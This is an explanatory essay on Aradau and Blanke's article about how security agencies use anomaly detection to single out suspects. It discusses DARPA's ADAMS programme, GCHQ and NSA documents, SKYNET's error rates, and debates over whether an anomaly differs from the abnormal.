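# Aradau and Blanke's "Governing others": anomaly detection and the people it marks as suspect

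## What is the article about, and what was it responding to?

*Governing others*, by Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke, examines how intelligence and security agencies search very large collections of data for people who may be dangerous. The *European Journal of International Security* published it online in November 2017 and in its February 2018 issue. Aradau is a professor of international politics at King's College London. Blanke, whose work joins computing and philosophy, was then a reader in social and cultural informatics there. They ask how an agency comes to know someone as an "other", a person it sets apart from "us" and treats as different or dangerous. Scholars call the practices that do this "othering". The question comes from Aradau's field, but the material comes largely from Blanke's, because there are too many records for anyone to read and software has to sort them first.

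The article centres on anomaly detection, in which software learns the regularities in a set of data and flags data points, moments or patterns that depart from them. In supervised learning, people supply examples they have already labelled, such as honest and fraudulent payments, and the software learns to tell them apart. In unsupervised learning, the software has to find groupings and regularities in raw, unlabelled records. An agency looking for terrorists has few labelled examples, which makes unsupervised learning attractive. In 2011, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, set out research problems for mathematicians in a secret document, the *HIMR Data Mining Research Problem Book* (2016). The first of its four areas is "beyond supervised learning".

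### Fort Hood and the ADAMS programme

The article opens with the shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas, where Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot dead thirteen people on 5 November 2009. Just under a year later DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, invited proposals for technology that might spot such a person beforehand. The call, *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS)* (2010), offered about $35 million over roughly two years. It focused on the insider threat, meaning harmful actions by someone an organisation already trusts, and in particular on people who had started out as "good guys". Hasan was an American officer on an American base, so the usual picture of an enemy from outside was little help. DARPA wrote that analysts in such cases "don't know where to look or what to look for".

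DARPA pictured Fort Hood as a graph, a network in which the nodes are people and the links are e-mails or text messages between them. The base had about 65,000 personnel. One year of data would give at least 14,950,000 nodes and 4,680,000,000 links, or 230 nodes and 72,000 links for each person on the base. More than 99 in 100 of the people in the graph would therefore be outsiders, included because they had exchanged messages with someone at Fort Hood.

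According to DARPA, no established technique could find anomalies in data of this size with an acceptable rate of false positives, that is, harmless cases that a detector flags. The call's sample figures help explain the worry. In them, 0.1% of a population is malicious, a fifth of the malicious are active on any given day, and one operator can make about 60 first reviews of alerts a day. At Fort Hood this would mean 65 malicious people, 13 of them active. Even a very good detector, one that caught all 13 and wrongly flagged only one in a hundred of everybody else, would raise about 660 alerts a day. That is enough work for eleven operators, and some 98% of the alerts would be false. Future killers are surely rarer than one in a thousand, which would make the proportion of false alerts even higher. David Bader of Georgia Tech, where researchers worked on ADAMS under contract, said that an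 analyst might have time to investigate five anomalies a day out of thousands.

DARPA expected that flagging anomalies alone would produce too many false positives, so it proposed to filter and rank them. The software would first find anomalies in the structure of the graph, then use contextual information to discard most of them, then rank the rest by threat. Counter-intelligence staff would criticise the ranking, and the software would learn from their criticism. The test data would also contain staged attacks, so that developers could check what the system caught. People's ideas of what looks threatening therefore enter at nearly every stage after the first, and suspects are not identified from the data alone. DARPA's summary of the finished programme, *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales*, treats an anomaly only as a cue to collect more information.

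Fort Hood is also a slightly awkward symbol of the search for unknown patterns. The traces that DARPA quoted from the press included an internet post from May 2009, under the name "NidalHasan", that praised suicide bombers. An analyst who thought to look for such posts could have searched for them directly, without an anomaly detector.

### The corner with no target and no query

GCHQ drew this same distinction between searches where analysts know what to ask and searches where they do not. Slides that the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked (GCHQ, 2012) contain a scheme that the agency had worked out with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). The scheme sorts analysts' work by whether they know their target and whether they know their query, the question to put to the database.

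| | Known query | Unknown query |
|---|---|---|
| **Known target** | Target tracking | Target-based discovery and development |
| **Unknown target** | Behaviour-based discovery | Anomaly detection |

The slides describe databases that answer the kinds of questions in the first column. "Where has my target been?" is a known query about a known target. "Who visits suspicious websites?" is also a known query, but it returns a list of people the analyst may never have heard of. In the upper right cell, the analyst has a name but no settled question. In the lower right, the analyst has neither a name nor a description of the behaviour that would give someone away. This "unknown unknowns" corner is the one that matters for Aradau and Blanke.

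The agencies' favourite image for their work is the haystack. In *The signature of security*, Aradau quotes the former GCHQ director Iain Lobban, who compared the internet to an enormous hay field from which his agency gathered hay that might contain needles. The comparison assumes that the searcher knows what a needle looks like. In the anomaly detection cell the searcher doesn't know, and software can report only that one stalk is unlike the others.

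The hay is mostly metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when, without its content. According to the 2012 slides, GCHQ took in about 50 billion "events" a day. An event is a metadata record, as The Intercept (2015) explained when it reported on the leaked files. In March 2009, 41% of the records in one GCHQ store, Black Hole, concerned people's web browsing, the largest share of any type. The border between metadata and content depends on rules as much as on technology. In *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*, Aradau and Blanke (2015) cite a British parliamentary committee's example, in which a record that someone visited a search engine counts as communications data, but the full web address, which includes the search terms, counts as content.

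Little in the leaked documents suggests that GCHQ did much of its searching through anomaly detection. In the slides, "large usage" appears only for the two cells of the matrix with a known target. For the anomaly detection cell, which has neither target nor query, the engineers were still asking whether they could build something that responded quickly, perhaps only over recent data. The slides also list "noticing change" and prediction among the challenges ahead. Passages from the 2011 problem book, which the national security blog emptywheel reproduces in *Data Mining Research Problem Book, Working Thread*, give a similar picture. Target discovery at GCHQ had mainly meant looking for known ways of operating. When analysts had seen one group of targets do something deliberate and unusual, they looked for others who did the same. They also had little patience for false positives. Three leads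 were worth an analyst's time if one was probably good, but three hundred were not if only five were good. The matrix is therefore decent evidence that the agencies included anomaly detection in their plans, but much weaker evidence that it had become a normal way of finding suspects. An argument about how security has changed needs some evidence of that normal use.

### Earlier accounts of the dangerous other

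Aradau and Blanke were writing for scholars who already had several theories of how security creates its "others". In *Writing Security* (1992), a foundational book in this literature, David Campbell argued that a state's foreign policy both responds to existing dangers and defines who its citizens are by interpreting what is different as dangerous. When American leaders warned of communism abroad, they were also defining what it meant to be American.

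Securitisation theory, which scholars in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s, holds that an issue such as migration becomes a matter of security when someone with authority says it threatens the community's survival and an audience accepts this. Many readers have found in the theory the opposition between friend and enemy that the jurist Carl Schmitt placed at the root of politics. In both theories somebody has to say, more or less in public, who the threat is, whereas a program can flag a row in a database without any such statement or audience.

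The sociologist Didier Bigo turned from what leaders say to what security professionals do. In a 2014 article, he divided the people who control Europe's borders into three groups: the military and navy, border guards and police, and database analysts. Each has its own routines and its own idea of what a border is for. Aradau and Blanke are closest to the third group. But an analyst's flag can end up on a border guard's screen, and in a note they object to the suggestion that the groups' ways of marking difference belong to separate worlds.

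Risk profiling comes closer still to their subject. It sorts people into categories such as high or low risk by traits chosen in advance. An airport might give extra attention to passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket. The other is then the "risky abnormal", someone who falls in the wrong part of a distribution. Work on surveillance adds the "data double", a second self that institutions assemble from a person's scattered records and may act on without ever meeting the person. Scholars usually credit this idea to a 2000 article by Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson.

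Both ideas explain a lot about a border post or a credit check, but they apply less well to the empty corner of GCHQ's matrix. A profile requires someone to have decided which traits matter, and there nobody has. A data double represents a particular person, but the analyst in that corner is still trying to find out which of many millions of records point to a person worth singling out. Aradau and Blanke therefore set aside the identification of individuals by their bodies, through fingerprints or face scans, and ask how techniques that compute over whole masses of data produce a suspect in the first place.

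### The thesis and its sources

Aradau and Blanke argue that the other of big-data security is the anomaly, rather than the enemy or the risky abnormal. Software makes the anomaly knowable by its lack of resemblance to everything around it, so a logic of similarity and dissimilarity joins the older pairs of friend and enemy, normal and abnormal. The "algorithmic subject" of the title is the person as known through an algorithm, here as a suspect. Aradau and Blanke trace three forms of the anomaly, called dots, spikes and nodes, and use a short history of the word "anomaly" to support its distinction from the abnormal. They conclude that anomaly detection is more than another variety of othering. They call it a "mutation in the logics of security" and find critical scholars' existing vocabulary inadequate for it.

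This is first of all a claim about concepts, and it fits the way Aradau works. In a 2019 interview with Hoijtink and Leese, *Technology, agency, critique*, Aradau said that having too few concepts was a greater worry than having too many, because scholars invent them to make sense of varied practices. A reader can accept that "anomaly" picks out something that "enemy" and "abnormal" miss and still doubt that security as a whole has mutated. The claim about security depends on what agencies do, so the sources are important for judging it.

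The agencies do not open their systems to outsiders. In their 2015 paper, Aradau and Blanke assumed that the secret methods were unlikely to differ widely from the state of the art in universities and companies, so the published computing literature could serve as a guide to them. For the article on anomaly, which followed a paper on prediction with big data from earlier in 2017, they combined the Snowden documents with declassified material, the British government's published arguments for bulk powers, and independent reviews. They read these alongside the computing literature, particularly survey papers on detecting anomalies and outliers (observations far from the others). The assumption is reasonable for the mathematics, but it is little help in working out which of the available methods an agency runs, on whom, or what the staff do with the output.

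Most of the documents have the same gap. DARPA's call describes technology that did not yet exist. The GCHQ slides are an engineering presentation about capacity, and the problem book lists things that GCHQ could not yet do well. Journalists had also selected which documents to publish. Christopher Parsons, who advised them on the Snowden files, recalls in *GCHQ Summaries* that some highly interesting documents never appeared because publication would have harmed national security. According to Parsons's summary of the problem book, GCHQ wanted to use data mining to detect hostile activity on networks, including botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. An anomaly of that sort is at first only a machine behaving strangely, and someone still has to connect it with a person.

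The documents that accompanied the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Bill* (2016) included a 47-page operational case for bulk powers, written to persuade Parliament that the agencies needed them. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reviewed that case in a report also titled *Investigatory Powers Bill* (2016). Anderson and the review team studied classified material that the government had given to a parliamentary committee, and the agencies offered them case studies beyond those in the published document. Aradau and Blanke had access to Anderson's public report but not to the files behind it.

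## How does software single out a person as an anomaly?

Aradau and Blanke sort the techniques by whether an anomaly appears in the data as a dot, a spike or a node. A dot is a case that lies far from the others when software plots them all in an abstract space. A spike is a moment when an activity departs from its past pattern. A node is a position in a network, and it counts as anomalous when its links differ from those of the positions around it.

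"Governing others" uses a 2009 survey by the computer scientists Varun Chandola, Arindam Banerjee and Vipin Kumar, who distinguish point, contextual and collective anomalies. A point anomaly is a single record unlike the rest, such as a card payment a hundred times the usual size. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting, like a large heating bill in July. In a collective anomaly, each record looks ordinary but the group is unusual. Dots are point anomalies, spikes are mostly contextual, and the closed loops that analysts look for in networks are collective. The categories match only roughly, since a big enough spike is odd in any context, and a single phone with ten thousand contacts is both a node and a point anomaly.

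### Dots

In 1979 West German police were searching Frankfurt for members of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group. Investigators guessed that the fugitives rented flats under false names and paid their bills in cash. They took the records of electricity customers who paid in cash and removed every name they could match to a real person in other registers. The few names left included an alias of Rolf Heissler, and police arrested him. Aradau and Blanke, who take the case from Richard Clutterbuck's *Terrorism in an Unstable World* (1994), contrast it with an example from Colleen McCue's textbook on data mining for crime and intelligence analysts. McCue starts with records of conference calls but no description of a suspicious one. Clustering software groups similar calls, and the analyst then tries to work out what the groups mean.

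In the terms of GCHQ's matrix, the Frankfurt police had a known query and an unknown target, while for McCue both were unknown. The two cases differ a little less than this suggests, because the police also found Heissler through an oddity, a name with an electricity bill but no other trace, and McCue's software could compare the calls only on the measurements it received.

Five invented calls show how much depends on those measurements. For each call, an analyst records the day of the month and the number of participants: (20,10), (21,11), (22,10), (21,9) and (3,3). Each measurement is a dimension of the feature space, and each call is a point in it. The usual distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The small call on the 3rd is the outlier because its nearest neighbour, (20,10), is √(17² + 7²), or about 18.4, away, while every other call has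 a neighbour at a distance of √2, or about 1.4.

Now the analyst adds the length of each call, which is 120 minutes for (21,9) and 30 minutes for the rest. The long call is then about 90 from its nearest neighbour and becomes the outlier. If the analyst enters the length in hours, the call on the 3rd is the outlier again. Analysts commonly divide each measurement by its standard deviation so that the units no longer matter. Here that also makes the call on the 3rd the outlier, but by a much smaller margin.

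| Measurements | Nearest neighbour of the call on the 3rd | Nearest neighbour of the long call | Nearest neighbour of each other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, participants | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus length in minutes | 18.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus length in hours | 18.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| All three, each divided by its standard deviation | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The callers' behaviour is the same in every row. If the software treats the day of the month as a plain number, it places the 1st thirty days from the 31st, although the two can be consecutive days. If a second small call takes place at (3,4), the two early calls are a distance of 1 apart, closer than any pair in the main group, and this method no longer flags either. This is a problem for agencies looking for plotters, who often behave like one another. Measuring the distance to the fifth or tenth nearest neighbour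 instead can avoid it, but somebody has to choose the number.

Engineers working on real data face the same choices. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* describes a detector that Senator, Goldberg and colleagues built under ADAMS, DARPA's programme on insider threats. They computed over 100 features of an employee's day at the computer, such as the number of print jobs, and a retired intelligence officer advised on how malicious behaviour would show up in them. They compared each day with everybody's days, everybody's activity on that date, the person's peer group and the person's own history. Ranking a day against the same person's other days worked best. Under that ranking, an employee who suddenly prints fifty pages after never printing stands out, while one who prints a thousand every day does not.

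### Spikes

Spikes also depend on comparing a person with their own past. A "burner" is a cheap phone that somebody uses briefly and throws away. Bruce Schneier, whose *Data and Goliath* (2015) is among the article's sources, describes an NSA programme that looks for phones that people switch on, use for a while and then never use again. The programme links one burner to the next through their patterns of use. Even if every call on such a phone is ordinary, the phone stands out because it is silent, then active for some weeks, then silent again, and perhaps because another phone starts calling the same numbers just as the first goes dead. A tourist's prepaid SIM card leaves much the same record, except that no other phone takes over from it.

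The article's other main example is a program that Twitter released for anyone to use in January 2015, after noticing jumps in the number of photos uploaded on Christmas Eve and New Year's Eve. A fixed threshold works badly on such data, because a volume of tweets that is routine in the evening may be extraordinary at four in the morning. As Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017) explain in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, the program estimates the regular cycle and subtracts it from the data, along with the median of the whole series. This leaves the residual, the part of each value that the cycle does not account for.

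The program then applies the extreme Studentized deviate test, or ESD, to the residuals. It finds the value furthest from the centre and divides that distance by a measure of spread:

C = max |x − centre| / spread

It compares C with a critical value, which depends on the number of data points and the chosen confidence level. It then removes the extreme value and repeats, up to a maximum number of anomalies that the user sets. The number of anomalies is the number of the last round in which C exceeded its critical value.

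ESD is a classical statistical test. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, specifies it for data that follow an approximately normal distribution, or bell curve. Hochenbaum and colleagues knew that their raw data were rarely, if ever, normal, which is partly why they removed the cycle, leaving residuals with a single peak. But the test's critical values are still calculated on the assumption that the data are normal. This is a problem for the claim that an anomaly is something other than a statistically abnormal case, because one of Aradau and Blanke's own examples uses a test of statistical abnormality to find anomalies. Whether the regularities that software computes are also free of social norms is a separate question.

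The choice of measures for centre and spread affects what gets flagged, just as the choice of units did for the conference calls. The textbook version of ESD uses the mean and the standard deviation. A few huge values can inflate both, so the test can miss real anomalies. Twitter's engineers replaced them with the median and the median distance from it. On one very disturbed series, the test flagged 1.11% of the data with the textbook measures and 29.68% with the replacements.

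Whether a flag is correct also depends on what the analyst is looking for. Twitter's capacity engineers cared about traffic high enough to strain the servers, so they counted an odd surge at a quiet hour as a false positive. Across ten measures of user activity, an average of 43% of the flagged points were correct by their standard, while all were correct by the standard of staff who studied changes in user behaviour and set their threshold on the residuals.

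The program doesn't single out a person, because it monitors totals such as tweets per minute or the load on a processor. A spike on Christmas Eve, for example, comes from millions of people. Twitter did suggest using it to find bots and spammers by detecting sudden changes in follower counts. The article also cites COMPA, a system for finding hijacked social media accounts. COMPA is closer to what an intelligence agency would want, because it builds a profile of each account's habits and flags messages that depart from them.

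### Nodes

Security agencies analysed networks of contacts long before they had anomaly detectors. In contact chaining, an analyst starts from a known suspect's phone number, looks at whom that person calls, then at whom those people call. In its 2011 problem book, GCHQ called this "the single most common method used for target discovery" (quoted in Aradau and Blanke, *Algorithmic Reason*, 2022). Contact chaining cannot find a group with no link to any known suspect.

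NSA slides from 2008 on XKeyscore, a system for searching internet data, raise that problem and recommend looking for "anomalous events". The examples are a person whose language is out of place in the region, a person who uses encryption and a person who searches the web for "suspicious stuff". To look for suspicious searches, an analyst must already have an idea of what is suspicious, so that example hardly counts as searching without a query. The encryption example is out of date, because most websites and messaging apps now encrypt by default and nearly everyone uses them.

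GCHQ's problem book has a purer example, the closed loop. In a closed loop of four phones, the owners all call one another and nobody else. Three contacts per phone is normal, and no single call is unusual. The group is odd because it has all six possible links inside it and none to the outside. Software can search for this shape without any information about the owners, who might be plotters with burner phones or a family that bought phones for a holiday. Other shapes can be just as odd, so somebody has to choose which one to search for. Charu Aggarwal, an IBM researcher whose textbook the article uses heavily, writes that in a network there are "virtually an unlimited number of ways that outliers could be defined".

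### SKYNET and the journalist

The article's most troubling example is SKYNET, an NSA project that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It is also the one example for which an agency's own error rates are public, in the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides dated June of that year. The team wanted to find people who used their phones in similar ways to known couriers, "without using any call chaining techniques". It had about 55 million phones to search, all seen in Pakistan and none seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. For each phone, software computed 80 features of calling and travel. Couriers, for instance, travelled more than typical Pakistanis.

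The team had seven known pairs of phone number and SIM card. It trained the software on six pairs at a time and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, whose users the team assumed were innocent. The first detector measured how far each phone was from the average courier. Even with a threshold so strict that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the other phones when using all the features, and 43% when using only outgoing activity. A similar method had done much better in earlier trials against a different comparison group, so the error rate depends on who the innocent people are as well as on the couriers.

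The team then tried a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their votes. At the same 50% miss rate, the false alarm rate fell to 0.18%. The team next added phone numbers from agency reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only those whose travel looked "interesting". The false alarm rate then fell to 0.008%.

That is a remarkably low figure, but it rests on very few cases. Half of seven couriers is three or four, and 0.008% of 100,000 phones is eight. If that rate held across all 55 million phones, the software would wrongly flag about 4,400 of them. At 0.18%, it would wrongly flag 99,000. To test the software on the full population, the NSA counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones it had already marked for monitoring. It found 21, while a random draw of 500 would contain fewer than one on average. The software did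 better than chance, but a phone the agency was already monitoring may not belong to a courier, and the count doesn't show whether any of the other 479 do.

According to the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan. The slides label him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan was the broadcaster's Islamabad bureau chief, and later sued the US government. A reporter who covers militant groups has good reasons to travel where their couriers go and to call some of the same people, and the software had no feature that could distinguish reporters from couriers.

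Aradau and Blanke treat SKYNET as anomaly detection. In their 2022 book, they point to a small cluster that stands apart in one of the slides' images, and describe Zaidan as part of an anomalous pattern in a network. They also acknowledge that SKYNET built on earlier targets' metadata "to then derive both similar and unusual behaviour". "Similar" fits the evidence better than "unusual". A random forest trained on known couriers is supervised learning, and it gives a high score to phones that resemble theirs. Such phones are unusual among Pakistani phones, but so are millions of others that score low because they are unusual in some other way.

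A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), makes the project look even more conventional. Analysts had a rough outline of the couriers' route "as described by the targets". They asked who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and who travelled to or from Peshawar every other Sunday. They also looked for frequent changes of handset, phones that only received calls, and people one or two links away from known suspects, which brought back contact chaining. A person then reviewed and prioritised the travel reports. Nearly all of this belongs under behaviour-based discovery in GCHQ's matrix. SKYNET is good evidence that an agency could turn an innocent man into a suspect through his metadata, but poor evidence that it did so by looking for unknown unknowns.

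### Rare attackers and false alarms

The rarity of attackers is already a problem with DARPA's sample figures, and it is a bigger one when there is only one attacker to find. At Fort Hood, a detector that was certain to flag the attacker and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would raise about 65 false alarms and one true one, so a flagged person would have a 1.5% chance of being the attacker. To raise that chance to 50%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 65,000, or about 0.0015%. The best false-positive rate in the SKYNET slides is about five times higher, and at that rate SKYNET missed half the couriers.

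Whether 65 false alarms are too many depends on what happens next to the people wrongly flagged. Another automated check may do them little harm, but an interrogation, or something worse, is an injustice to each of them.

The published ADAMS results give a better idea of what anomaly detection can do, because the test was run by people who hadn't designed the detector. Senator and colleagues had records from about 5,500 employees of a real company, covering about 5.5 million actions a day. An independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, studied known cases of sabotage, theft and fraud and inserted traces of similar attacks into the records of real users. The planted activity affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day). The developers learned which activity was planted only after submitting their results.

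Senator and colleagues' best score was 0.979 on AUC, the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen malicious day above a randomly chosen innocent one. Random ranking would score 0.5. In a month of 22 working days, 5,500 people produce about 121,000 user-days, so at 0.979 the average malicious day would still rank below about 2,500 innocent ones. Some ranked much higher. Malicious days were up to 65 times as common among the 50 highest-ranked user-days as in the data overall, but with a base rate of 0.08%, that makes at most two or three of the 50. The researchers called the results encouraging and the system "not yet ready for deployment".

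A longer test produced weaker results. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues ran a combination of many detectors over eight months of data from the same company, with 27 planted attacks. The monthly AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. Five different methods each scored highest in at least one month, and nobody could have known which to trust without already knowing which activity was part of an attack. The researchers combined the methods for this reason, and on average the combination scored about 96% as well as the best single method of the month.

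Young and colleagues also report the strongest evidence for the idea that drew Aradau and Blanke to the subject, that software can find dangerous people without a description of what they do. Their combination outperformed detectors they had designed around particular suspected scenarios, although it drew on some of those detectors too. However, the red team confined each attack to a single calendar month and laid it over the records of someone who had until then behaved normally. Young and colleagues warn that an insider who turns malicious gradually can build up a baseline in which the new behaviour looks ordinary, and DARPA had specifically wanted to catch "good guys" who change. When *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reported on 16 months of data, the prototype was already on its way to operational users.

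## Does an anomaly differ from an enemy or an abnormal person?

A detector that compares a phone with other phones, or an employee's activity on one day with the same employee's activity on other days, doesn't need a description of an enemy. Aradau and Blanke argue that it doesn't need a description of an abnormal person either. They base this partly on the history of the words "abnormal" and "anomaly", which people now use almost interchangeably.

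### From the average man to uneven ground

In the 1830s and 1840s, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet used a method from astronomy to study people. Astronomers who measure a star's position several times get slightly different results, and the average is usually closest to the truth. Quetelet averaged the measurements of whole populations in the same way and called the result the average man. This figure was a kind of ideal, and real people differed from it much as faulty measurements differ from a star's true position.

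From the 1860s Francis Galton, the English founder of eugenics, used the same bell curve to rank people by how far they were above or below the average, with the most gifted at one end and the least gifted at the other. The average was now merely mediocre, and people far below it were considered abnormal.

"Normal" therefore came to mean both what is typical and what ought to be. The literary scholar Jürgen Link, whom Aradau and Blanke cite, separates the two meanings. He argues that every society has norms, but statistical normality arises only in societies that collect data about themselves. Risk profiling tends to combine the two meanings, since the "risky abnormal" is both unusual and undesirable.

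For a long time statisticians mostly treated outliers as a nuisance. One wild reading can distort an average, so they devised tests to decide which readings to distrust. In anomaly detection, the outlier is what the user wants to find. Aradau and Blanke cite a survey that dates the turn to research on anomalies themselves to around 2000. That seems a little late, because in 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning had already proposed detecting break-ins from abnormal patterns of use. The purpose also changed more than the mathematics did. To find spikes, Twitter's engineers adapted an extension of a test that Frank Grubbs had described decades earlier for suspect measurements.

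Aradau and Blanke draw on the French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem for an idea of the anomaly that doesn't depend on the bell curve. In *The Normal and the Pathological*, Canguilhem pointed out that "anomaly" comes from the Greek *an-omalos*, meaning uneven, as of rough ground, though people tend to hear *nomos*, law, in it, as if an anomaly broke a rule. "Abnormal" goes back to the Latin *norma*, a carpenter's square, and implies a standard that something fails to meet. The two ideas merged partly because French speakers paired the noun *anomalie*, which had lost its adjective, with the adjective *anormal*, which had no noun. In Canguilhem's strict sense, "anomaly" is a descriptive term, without the judgment implied by "abnormal". Someone whose heart is on the right side of the chest, for example, is anomalous but may be healthy.

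Aradau and Blanke find related uses of "anomaly" elsewhere. For Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, an anomaly was a result that the accepted theory gave no reason to expect and that might eventually lead to a new theory. DARPA treated anomalies in roughly the same way, as a reason to look again. Aradau and Blanke also cite the sociologist Nikolas Rose on the anomalies of the "neurochemical self", and the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy's preface to a book by Camille Fallen in which anomaly is described as creative in the title.

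Aradau and Blanke call "anomaly" a "supplementary" term, because similarity and dissimilarity join the older pairs without replacing them. In a note, they define "logics" in Michel Foucault's sense, as connections between things that remain different. An agency can therefore work with several logics at once. In the abstract they make a stronger claim, that the other appears as an anomaly "rather than the enemy or the risky abnormal". The first claim is easier to defend, because an analyst can see a person as an outlier while a minister calls the same person an enemy.

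### When the average case is the odd one out

A small example shows where the argument is right. Suppose nine people average 1, 1, 2, 2, 5.5, 9, 9, 10 and 10 calls a day. The group's mean is 5.5.

| Calls a day | Number of people | Distance from the mean | Distance to the nearest other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |

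The person who makes 5.5 calls matches Quetelet's average man exactly. This person would rank last of the nine by deviation from the mean, and would score zero on Twitter's version of the test, which measures from the median, since the median is also 5.5. But a detector that looks at nearest neighbours would flag this person first, because everybody else makes the same number of calls as someone else. An anomaly can therefore lie at the centre of a distribution, where a profile built to catch extreme callers would never find it.

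The anomaly in this example can still be defined statistically, though. The nine people form two groups, so a single bell curve describes them badly. A statistician could instead fit two curves, centred on 1.5 and 9.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The value 5.5 would then be eight standard deviations from either centre and by far the least probable of the nine. Nearest-neighbour methods don't require the analyst to assume one centre or any particular curve, but the case they pick out is still rare relative to a computed regularity, so it seems fair to call it statistically abnormal.

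Whether an anomaly is also abnormal, in the sense that implies a judgment, depends on what people do before and after the calculation. Beforehand, someone chooses the measurements and the threshold, and a terrorism expert will pick measurements that seem related to terrorism.

The NSA's XKeyscore slides give examples of anomalies, such as using encryption or speaking a language that is out of place, that the agency already connected with danger. Speaking Finnish in Peshawar is rare, but so is playing the harp there, and the slides don't list harpists. Calling a language "out of place" also requires some view of who belongs where. Aradau and Blanke partly acknowledge this in a note, where they suggest comparing anomaly detection with older techniques for sensing what is "out of place".

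Practitioners also mix the language of anomaly and abnormality. Colleen McCue, whose textbook is the source of the article's example of unlabelled conference calls, writes of deviation from normal. Aradau and Blanke admit that "anomaly" has often been a synonym for abnormality and even pathology, and that Canguilhem's distinction between describing and judging is problematic. The distinction is especially hard to maintain in security work because an agency runs a detector to decide whom to investigate, whereas an anatomist can just record that a heart is on the right side.

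### Has the abnormal really gone away?

The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli had looked at the same kind of software and kept the older word, "abnormal". In the abstract of his talk *Anomaly Detection* (2015), he called the technique a "mathematization of the abnormal". On this view, pattern and anomaly are inseparable. Software can detect an anomaly only against a regular pattern, and it obtains the pattern by evening out the differences between cases.

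A longer essay by Pasquinelli, *Arcana Mathematica Imperii*, traces how norms came to be computed. One forerunner is Jack Maple, a New York transit policeman who in the late 1980s mapped the subway on 55 feet of wall and marked violent crimes in crayon. Maple looked for patterns in the marks, and the police later computerised the method. More recently, software from Ayasdi, a data-analysis company with funding from DARPA, found 13 new positions in basketball, where players already knew five. The new positions were not in any rulebook, but a player can now be typical or untypical of one. Pasquinelli concludes that the norm is "no longer validated from above, but statistically computed from below", and that the border between normal and abnormal moves as the numbers change.

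Pasquinelli disagrees with Aradau and Blanke partly over the word "norm". All three describe a regularity that software computes from data, and a boundary that shifts when the data change. Pasquinelli calls that regularity a norm, while Aradau and Blanke stress that nobody set it as a standard. More substantively, Pasquinelli adds that earlier norms are already in the data and influence the new ones. In phone records from a city where few women travel alone, a woman who does so will look anomalous, although no programmer wrote a rule about women.

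Anthony Amicelle's manuscript on financial policing, whose title begins "Bringing the abnormal back in", suggests that analysts may not have to choose between the two vocabularies. In a note, Aradau and Blanke praise it for showing that different understandings of normality and abnormality are not mutually exclusive and support different types of knowledge. A bank might flag one transfer because it matches a known method of laundering money, and another because the customer has never sent money abroad before. This fits the modest claim that logics coexist better than it fits the bolder one.

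The most serious challenge comes from the political theorists Merav Amir and Hagar Kotef, who examined security systems that their makers designed to avoid prejudice. Their 2018 article, *In-secure identities*, describes video systems at train stations that record how long passengers stay on the platform, how fast they walk and in which direction, and learn what is usual. Nobody programmes the systems to look for particular acts; they raise an alert about anyone whose behaviour departs from the usual pattern. According to the developers, the software often picks out homeless people, beggars and people considering suicide.

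This system is very close to anomaly detection as Aradau and Blanke define it, with a baseline learned from the data and no list of suspicious traits. Yet it mostly flags people whom society already regards as abnormal. Most people on a platform are there to catch a train, so the baseline reflects how passengers behave, and someone with nowhere else to sit behaves differently. The evidence is thin, since it comes from an interview with one company's chief executive and algorithm developer, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to many public places.

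Amir and Kotef's main case is the full-body scanner at airports. Its millimetre waves pass through clothing but don't reliably distinguish objects from flesh, so the software compares each passenger's shape with a model of the body built from aggregated measurements. An officer chooses the male or female model by pressing a blue or a pink button. If the officer presses the wrong one, the passenger's breasts or genitals can set off an alert as though they were hidden objects. Transgender passengers are therefore especially likely to face a pat-down, as are people with medical devices such as stoma bags.

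The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used to say that the software detected "anomalies" on passengers' bodies. After complaints, it told officers in December 2015 to say "alarm" instead, but it changed neither the algorithm nor the scanning procedure. The TSA explained that officers "clear the alarm, not the individual". This follows Canguilhem's distinction between a neutral fact, here about a shape, and a judgement about a person, though the distinction probably means little to the passenger who gets searched.

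Amir and Kotef explain these cases with Foucault's distinction between two senses of "normal". In the first, a norm is a model set in advance, and people are normal if they can conform to it. In the second, the normal is whatever measurement finds to be frequent. Security agencies adopted the second sense to escape the first, but Amir and Kotef argue that the two cannot be kept separate, because people have already learned to sort and describe bodies by social norms before anyone measures them.

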